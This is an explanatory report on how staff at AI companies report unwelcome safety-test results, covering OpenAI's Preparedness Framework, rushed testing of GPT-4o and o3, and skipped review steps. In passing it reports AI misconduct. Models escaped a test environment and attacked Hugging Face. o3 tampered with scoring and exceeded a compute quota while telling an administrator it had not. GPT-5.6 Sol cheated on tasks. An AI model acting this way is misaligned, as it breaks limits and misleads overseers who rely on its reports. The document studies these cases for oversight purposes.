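# When safety-minded staff at AI companies report unwelcome test results: the known cases, and whether belief in AI risk makes people more candid

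## What counts as an inconvenient test result, and who inside a company can report one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before releasing it. Some tests measure how well the product works. Others check for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and whether it deceives its operators or acts outside the limits they set. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The large developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which evaluations they run, which results trigger safeguards and who decides.

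An inconvenient result is a test finding, or a fact about how the company tested, that gives the company a reason to delay, restrict or cancel a release. The company that runs the tests also loses money if a result delays a launch. Employees usually know of an inconvenient result before anyone else.

### From checkpoint to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, describes the company's process in some detail. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, it looks for ways AI could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

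Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, that call for stated safeguards. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them, all without human guidance. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified them.

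Near the end of a model's training, engineers give testers a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training. Customers may eventually get a different version, so a test result can become outdated. To find the most the model can do, the testers use a variant that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Automated tests come first, each with a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results seem to call for it, slower work follows, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

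The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. OpenAI calls this decision a holistic judgment, so scores alone do not settle it. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report, and the group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or finds the protections insufficient.

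The group advises, but the chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting them; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At launch, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards but may omit sensitive details. For models covered by Californian or European law, it also writes a formal model report, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

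OpenAI has been changing this process since July 2026, when models it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. The High and Critical levels were still in use that month, when OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

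Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two internal reports parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI's 2025 text still commits it to halt at Critical, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

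### Five kinds of inconvenient report

Bad news can enter this process at several points, and it takes five main forms.

- A dangerous finding: in August 2026 OpenAI's early tests of Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
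- A threshold reached without its safeguards: outside critics said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without a protection its own framework required.
- Too little time: testers get a few days for work that needs weeks, a complaint that people made about the testing windows for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.
- A skipped step: a developer evaluates one checkpoint, trains the model further and ships the later version without repeating the tests.
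- Testing without adequate monitoring: OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters in the account of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A dangerous finding has data behind it, and another team can rerun the test. OpenAI itself confirmed the Astra finding on September 1, when it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* after further evaluations. A complaint about too little time for testing is much harder to check, because the evidence would have to come from tests that nobody ran.

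Claims about missing safeguards often depend on how the requirement is worded. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics said OpenAI lacked a required safeguard against the model acting against its developer's intentions during heavy use inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and said the model had not shown such autonomy. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. This favors the critics, although one could fairly read the description as the reason for the requirement and therefore as its limit.

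The same argument came up again after the Hugging Face attack, during which the models reportedly worked alone for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. He conceded that the threshold was somewhat vague, since it mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack may not qualify. An employee who believes the company has crossed a line can run into the same difficulty, because people may agree on the facts and still dispute whether they amount to a breach.

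### Where an employee can take it

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages employees to discuss safety worries with colleagues and managers first. A manager can have a test rerun, get the testers a few more days or raise the issue in a launch meeting. If that fails, employees can report the worry to the Compliance department, anonymously if they wish, through a service called the Integrity Line.

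How a company handles a report depends on how it classifies it. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to an investigator, interviews and an update within 30 days. It treats most other safety worries, including "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", as AI safety concerns. For these, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. It may conclude that they are and close the matter, or it may escalate to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. A tester who can show that someone skipped a step on purpose therefore has a stronger procedure available than one who thinks the testing was rushed.

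OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can demand more evidence or recommend against a release, but only the board can overrule the chief executive. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured an unusual commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). On paper, the directors are the people best insulated from commercial pressure, but they are also the furthest from the test data and depend on someone else to bring it to them.

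Reporting a result outside the company carries more risk. External evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can offer a second opinion that executives do not control. But OpenAI promises such testing only when it judges that a release warrants it and when the testing is "available and feasible". It also treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee can speak to an evaluator the company has already given access, within the limits of that arrangement, but cannot send results to an evaluator without authorization.

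OpenAI tells staff that they may report to any government authority without notifying the company, and it names the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. A regulator can demand records and enforce whatever law applies, but it may be unable to enforce a company's voluntary promises. Employees' freedom to report to regulators was less clear in July 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment and severance agreements could penalize people who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

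Going to the press can force the company to answer publicly and can alert the other authorities, but it is the least protected route. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, and it notes that European law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports produced no action. After someone resigns, the employer can no longer threaten their job, but they also lose access to new results. Resigning can also draw attention, as it did when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and said that the company put shiny products ahead of safety.

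A written ban on retaliation, such as OpenAI's, offers limited protection. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that internal policies generally do not create rights that an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably try internal reporting first, so the figure does not show that it is the riskier choice, only that using approved channels does not guarantee safety.

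### Why commercial incentives work against reporting

A tester who reports a problem close to a launch date is asking colleagues to stop work. When OpenAI was tightening its training safeguards in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin.

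Competition makes it more expensive to delay a release over an inconvenient test result. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion by August 2026, with much of the growth following the release of a single model five weeks earlier, while Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). At that pace, a delay of a few weeks matters. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders said a pause in September had hurt the company competitively, and that they want common standards so that careful developers do not lose out. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective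 than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

Employees paid partly in shares also stand to lose money if a bad result delays a product or frightens investors. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's possible value at its planned stock market listing as high as $1 trillion. The risk to promotion is less visible. OpenAI forbids managers to demote people or cut their responsibilities for raising concerns, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Someone passed over for a better job after holding up a launch would have trouble proving why.

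A test report can make a model look safer than it is even if nobody lies and every number is true. OpenAI itself treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may reveal more capabilities. A tester who stops a little early will therefore tend to make the model look safer.

Companies also have an incentive to catch dangers, since missing one can lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. OpenAI, for example, lost weeks of training time because of the Hugging Face attack. But a delay is certain to hurt the company right away, while the harm from a missed danger is uncertain, comes later and may fall on outsiders.

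### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made one team responsible for reporting bad news upward. The Preparedness team ran evaluations, monitored and forecast risks, and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had given areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the change as streamlining.

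An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web printed the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that different people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

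There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, since a central risk team can end up filing warnings that are then forgotten, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner. The case against it is that testers may be less independent. If the person who receives a tester's report is also responsible for the launch date or decides on the tester's promotion, people can soften the report a little at each step without anyone suppressing it. OpenAI says the risk leads report to the head of safety, which partly addresses this concern if she also sets their priorities, rather than the teams around them.

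Dividing the work by subject can also make some risks harder to notice. OpenAI says some of the worst cyber risks arise when hacking skill combines with long-range autonomy. If different people test the two, neither result may look alarming until someone considers them together, so each tester needs to know who has the other result.

Given current incentives and procedures, candor is harder to explain than silence. Candor here means reporting an inconvenient result accurately to someone who can act on it, even when doing so hurts one's own interests. One possible source is conviction, a strongly held belief about AI risk that a person treats as a moral matter. Many people who work on AI safety have it. But they also tend to be the first to see bad results, and reporting those results is often part of their job, so they might speak up more than their colleagues without being any braver. Others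 may speak only once a law protects them or they have left the company. Candor could therefore come from conviction, duty, access to information or protection.

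## What did staff say about the time given to test GPT-4o and o3?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. People with inside knowledge of the testing later told journalists that OpenAI had rushed it, and others made the same complaint a year later about a model called o3. OpenAI had promised the White House in summer 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had adopted five months before the release.

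### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had fitted GPT-4o's evaluations for catastrophic harm into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry through the new testing procedure to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Employees complained about the schedule at the time, but it did not change. The three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

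Before testing had begun, OpenAI had also invited employees to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the celebration before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the person said.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was enough time but that the schedule had been "squeezed".

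The representative said he realized in April that time would be short and raised the problem with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. The team also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results.

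The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. OpenAI intended to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so employees would have had a launch to celebrate. The plan also made bad news easier to deliver, because a tester with an alarming result would only have been asking colleagues to switch versions rather than call off the launch. But the plan helped only if testers could find the problem within a week.

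GPT-4o passed, as the unhappy employees had expected. In the model's system card, OpenAI rated three of the four risk categories low and the fourth, persuasion, borderline medium. We can't tell from these scores whether a week was enough, since low scores could come from either a safe model or a hurried test.

The two sides agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. The representative's account is especially useful because he was defending the company and had a reason to play down the time pressure, but he said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". He had also reported the problem to executives before the launch, which was part of his job. The story contains little about how strongly he or the three critics felt about AI risk, so it is weak evidence that conviction made any of them more candid.

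William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said in a podcast interview that he had seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned before the GPT-4o tests, so he could not confirm what happened that week, but his account makes it less likely that the week was an exception. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in the future.

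### Days for o3, against months for GPT-4

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time further. Her article, which Goldbach (2025) copied into *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, drew on eight people familiar with the testing. They said staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had previously taken months, and they blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and had given some testers less than a week to evaluate it.

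One person testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. The tester called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", and said OpenAI was releasing models faster because of demand, even as the models became more useful as weapons.

The sources compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of evaluations. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the most specific evidence in the article that time matters, because a one-week test would have missed those capabilities, at least with the methods of 2022.

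However, OpenAI staff described the six months as a period of fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected material) for safety and ease of use, according to Fortune (2023), so the time was not all spent on testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (2023) describes how outside experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons spent months looking for the worst uses of GPT-4, but OpenAI was changing the model while outsiders tested it. One tester, Roya Pakzad, told the Financial Times (2023) that she still found overt stereotypes about marginalized communities in later versions. The fair comparison is therefore between o3's final testing window and a longer period in which people at OpenAI alternated between finding problems and fixing them.

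OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and could now finish sooner. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a few days after the article appeared. OpenAI wrote in the models' system card that METR's work on them had spanned 15 days. METR said it received access three weeks before the release, according to Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits*. Both figures are compatible with the Financial Times story, since the newspaper reported only that some testers had less than a week.

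METR was not satisfied with the time it had to test o3. It wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's...*. TechCrunch at first implied that METR had been given less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, but later clarified that METR had not meant this. The correction appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

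The testing was short, but it produced inconvenient findings, which OpenAI published. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where o3 had to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model 100 credits of computing time for a task and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

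Neither METR nor Apollo concluded that o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any area. These findings weaken the claim that a short window makes external testing worthless. But METR warned that it might not have been able to detect a model that was hiding its full abilities, and said that testing a model only after training can offer limited assurance.

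### Were testers examining the right version?

The Financial Times' sources also objected to OpenAI running safety tests on checkpoints and then updating the model before launch. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI told the newspaper that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions.

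OpenAI openly says that it runs some tests on versions of a model that aren't final. In its system card for o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model than o3, it listed a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested and cautioned that the released product might perform differently. The American and British government institutes that tested o1 before its release similarly wrote that an updated version might yield different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

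Testing an early version of a model matters more if later changes affect its dangerous abilities. A small correction to the model's tone is unlikely to improve its virology, but further training in programming could make it better at hacking. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which partly answers the complaint about testing early versions. METR's published work nevertheless relied on the earlier checkpoints. A shorter testing window makes this problem harder to avoid, because testers who wait for the final version lose days, and those who start early may test a version that is never released.

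Another complaint concerned OpenAI's commitment to fine-tune its models on specialized data, such as virology, to see whether they could then help with something like making a virus more transmissible. Such a test estimates what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and it goes further than removing the model's refusals. It is expensive because the company has to hire experts and assemble the data.

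According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had tested fine-tuned models only in a limited way, using an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the o3-mini system card gives a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company's original commitment to these tests but said the public deserved to know if it was not keeping it. He warned that without the tests, OpenAI could be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that its methods were the best available.

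Days later OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Adler wrote that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported. Other experts welcomed the update for its clearer risk categories.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind later in 2025. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, to find out whether an attacker could get it to the High level. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so the schedule also limited what the reviewers could propose.

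### How much does a short window miss?

A simple calculation shows why testers care about a few extra weeks. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any developer's data. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that testers would need 60 days to find on average, and that their chance of finding it is the same on each day until they do. The probability that they have found it after T days is

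P(T) = 1 − e^(−T/60)

Testers would have about an 11% chance of finding such a flaw in 7 days, 22% in 15 days, and 95% in 180 days, which is about the six months that GPT-4 had.

If automation makes the search ten times faster, a week of testing covers as much as 70 days did before and has a 69% chance of finding the flaw. To match the old six months in a single week, testing would have to be about 26 times faster. That is plausible for tests a company can run on many computers at once, so OpenAI's reply could be correct for some dangers.

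It is less convincing for dangers that a person has to think of first. If automation speeds up the search for only half the flaws, the chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw within a week is just 40%.

| Illustrative assumption | 7 days | 15 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 60 days on average | 11% | 22% | 95% |
| Same rate, but testers spend the first 5 days setting up | 3% | 15% | 95% |
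| Automation makes the whole search ten times faster | 69% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Automation makes the search ten times faster for half the flaws | 40% | 57% | 98% |

Setup uses up most of a short testing window, though it barely affects a long one. The dry runs before GPT-4o's launch were therefore important, because they moved work out of the testing week. Experience with earlier models helps in the same way, but less so when a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

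The time needed to find a problem also depends on how often it appears. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, as o3 did in METR's tests, there is about a 95% chance that it will cheat at least once in 300 independent attempts. A company can run these attempts at the same time, so having enough computers matters more than having more days. But even six months of testing may miss a problem that no test looks for. OpenAI had no test for flattery when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

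People also need time to read the results, and automation helps less with that. In 2024, the Preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group about the time available for analysis once the tests had run. A strange result may require someone to inspect the model's work, design a new test and run it, perhaps several times. If the launch is two days away, staff may have time to notice the result but not to find out what it means.

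The number of days spent on testing therefore doesn't prove by itself that the testing was weak. An outsider would also want to know how many attempts the testers made, how many hours experts spent, which version they had and how much of the model's reasoning they could see. But the burden of proof is mainly on OpenAI. It claims that automation made up for the lost months, and it could support this with figures, such as how quickly its current tests find the dangers that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

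### What is known about testing windows since o3?

Outside evaluators have sometimes disclosed how long they had to test a model. METR wrote that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. It had three weeks to test o3. Its reports also come out sooner than they used to, according to the dates in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR published its GPT-4o report in August 2024, about three months after the launch, and its o3 report on the day of the release.

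It is harder to say whether testers had more time in 2026. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June and listed the access it had received, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safety restrictions and the model's raw reasoning. It did not state how many days it had, although it has disclosed this before, so even METR does not report the length of its access consistently. A worrying result can still lead to more testing, as the early results for Astra did.

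The *kind* of access testers get has clearly improved since o3. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the findings might be misleading, which made METR more confident in the results. METR could not rule out hidden abilities in o3, and a few more days of the same testing would probably not have changed that.

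More time alone would not have solved the problem METR had in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

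METR treated none of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also noted that a traditional evaluation before release cannot check some risks, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR has begun to examine such risks in separate exercises, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October.

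METR had deeper access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the critics asked for

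None of the people quoted in either newspaper story asked OpenAI to cancel a model. The employees who complained about GPT-4o thought it would pass its tests but objected that the company was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. The o3 sources wanted more time and resources. Adler wanted OpenAI to test fine-tuned versions of its best models or say publicly that it was not. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no regulation required companies to tell the public about dangerous capabilities, and that competition would keep them building more capable models anyway.

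A company can refuse a request for more time more easily than a warning about a specific danger. But the request is also easier to make, because it doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous. Even so, the current employees who criticized the testing in these stories did so anonymously, which makes their accounts harder to check. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Adler used their names, but all three had already left OpenAI.

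## Which safety steps were reportedly skipped or missed, and who noticed?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a week is long enough to test a model, but a skipped step should be easier to establish because the company's actions can be compared with a rule. Someone still has to know both the rule and what the company did. In some of the known cases, someone who worked at the company noticed the skipped step. In others, the company reported itself, or outsiders identified the lapse from published documents.

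### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. Microsoft said in a paper on its safety policies that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an exit agreement that would have restricted what he could say. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022 by testing a new version of Bing on users in India without the board's approval. He said the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

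A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarized a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. The denial matters almost as much as the test because, for a while, the public had only a former employee's word against Microsoft's that the tests had used GPT-4.

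OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, but OpenAI's board learned of it by accident. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

The Indian test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The public didn't hear of the missing approval until seven months later.

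Outsiders had noticed something odd much earlier. In February 2023 the new Bing told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met the same chatbot months before. But these users could not tell which model they were talking to or whether a committee had approved it. Microsoft's explanation at the time, printed by Semafor, was that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". This explanation could be accurate about 2020 but omit what Microsoft tested in 2022.

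It is hard to say whether a review would have helped. By Microsoft's account, the board did review GPT-4, yet the chatbot that reached the wider public was still erratic. The stronger complaint is that if one partner can go ahead without the board's approval and without consequences, that sets a precedent that the board's decisions are only advice.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the board's review?

In the other known dispute about the Deployment Safety Board, the two sides disagree about whether the rule applied to GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

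The evidence comes mostly from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. In a deposition, McCauley said that Altman had been dishonest about the launch, including about the position of OpenAI's legal department. An expert witness on nonprofit governance testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was answering a hypothetical question and did not know the facts.

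Recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, is consistent with this account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. That is evidence about his general habits, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo reached a level of capability that triggered a review, or what the lawyers had advised.

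Both accusers might also be biased, since Musk owns a competing AI company and McCauley was on the board that dismissed Altman. But McCauley testified under oath about something she was well placed to know. The breach remains an allegation, though a fairly specific one. The trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so it was unlikely to settle the status of one model.

### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

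Anthropic reported its own lapses. In October 2024, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described its first review of how well it had followed the old one. It had found a few instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements".

ConductAtlas, a site that records company policies, reproduces details showing that Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late under its old policy, which required them every three months. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it answer many times and keeping the best answer. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. This margin was meant to keep a model that passed below the danger level even if the company scaled it up about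 sixfold before testing again.

The three days are the least important item, even though they got the most attention. A late test still produces a valid score, but leaving out standard techniques makes a model look less capable than it is, and leaving out the margin makes a pass weaker evidence about the next, larger model. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had trouble spotting either problem.

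Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk because its models were still far from the thresholds. Its new policy also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That is sensible if the old deadline was making the tests worse, but it also shows that a company has an advantage when it finds its own breach, because it can admit the breach and relax the requirement in the same document.

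None of the items had delayed a product or put a launch in doubt, and Anthropic alone chose what to include, so a skeptic could say it admitted only to things that did it little harm. I would still count the list as modest candor if it were clear who had been candid. Anthropic presented the findings as the product of a company review, so a worried tester may have pushed for them, or a compliance officer may have worked through a checklist.

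Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* give staff and outsiders more of a role. By May 2025 the policy included a process for employees to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. These reports enter the public record only if the company publishes them. The version that took effect in July 2026 has sections on published Risk Reports and on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get.

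### GPT-4.1 arrives without a system card

A missing document is the easiest lapse for an outsider to find. On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at programmers, without a system card. When journalists asked where it was, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

Nobody disputes what happened, but there is disagreement about whether it broke a promise. OpenAI told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Its revised Preparedness Framework, released the day after GPT-4.1, commits it to publishing test results for "major deployments". Neither "significant" nor "major" is tightly defined, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

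OpenAI's position has some merit. GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3, which came out two days later with a system card, and a weaker model is unlikely to add a new danger. But the public had to take this on trust, because a system card is where a company would show that a model is too weak to worry about. OpenAI was also already facing accusations that its safety reports came late, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In May it opened a web page with safety scores for its models, which answered part of the criticism, but it never published a system card for GPT-4.1.

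Critics have since used the same method, now with California's AI safety law to support their complaints. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including assessments of "loss of control", but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards for internal use

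In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI responded that the framework requires these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

The group based its case on OpenAI's own account. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that the company monitored its internal use of the model "asynchronously", so a warning might come only after the model had acted. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report for internal use would require, but claimed that the standard did not yet apply.

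The stakes were much higher than in the earlier cases because a California law, SB 53, had taken effect in January. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

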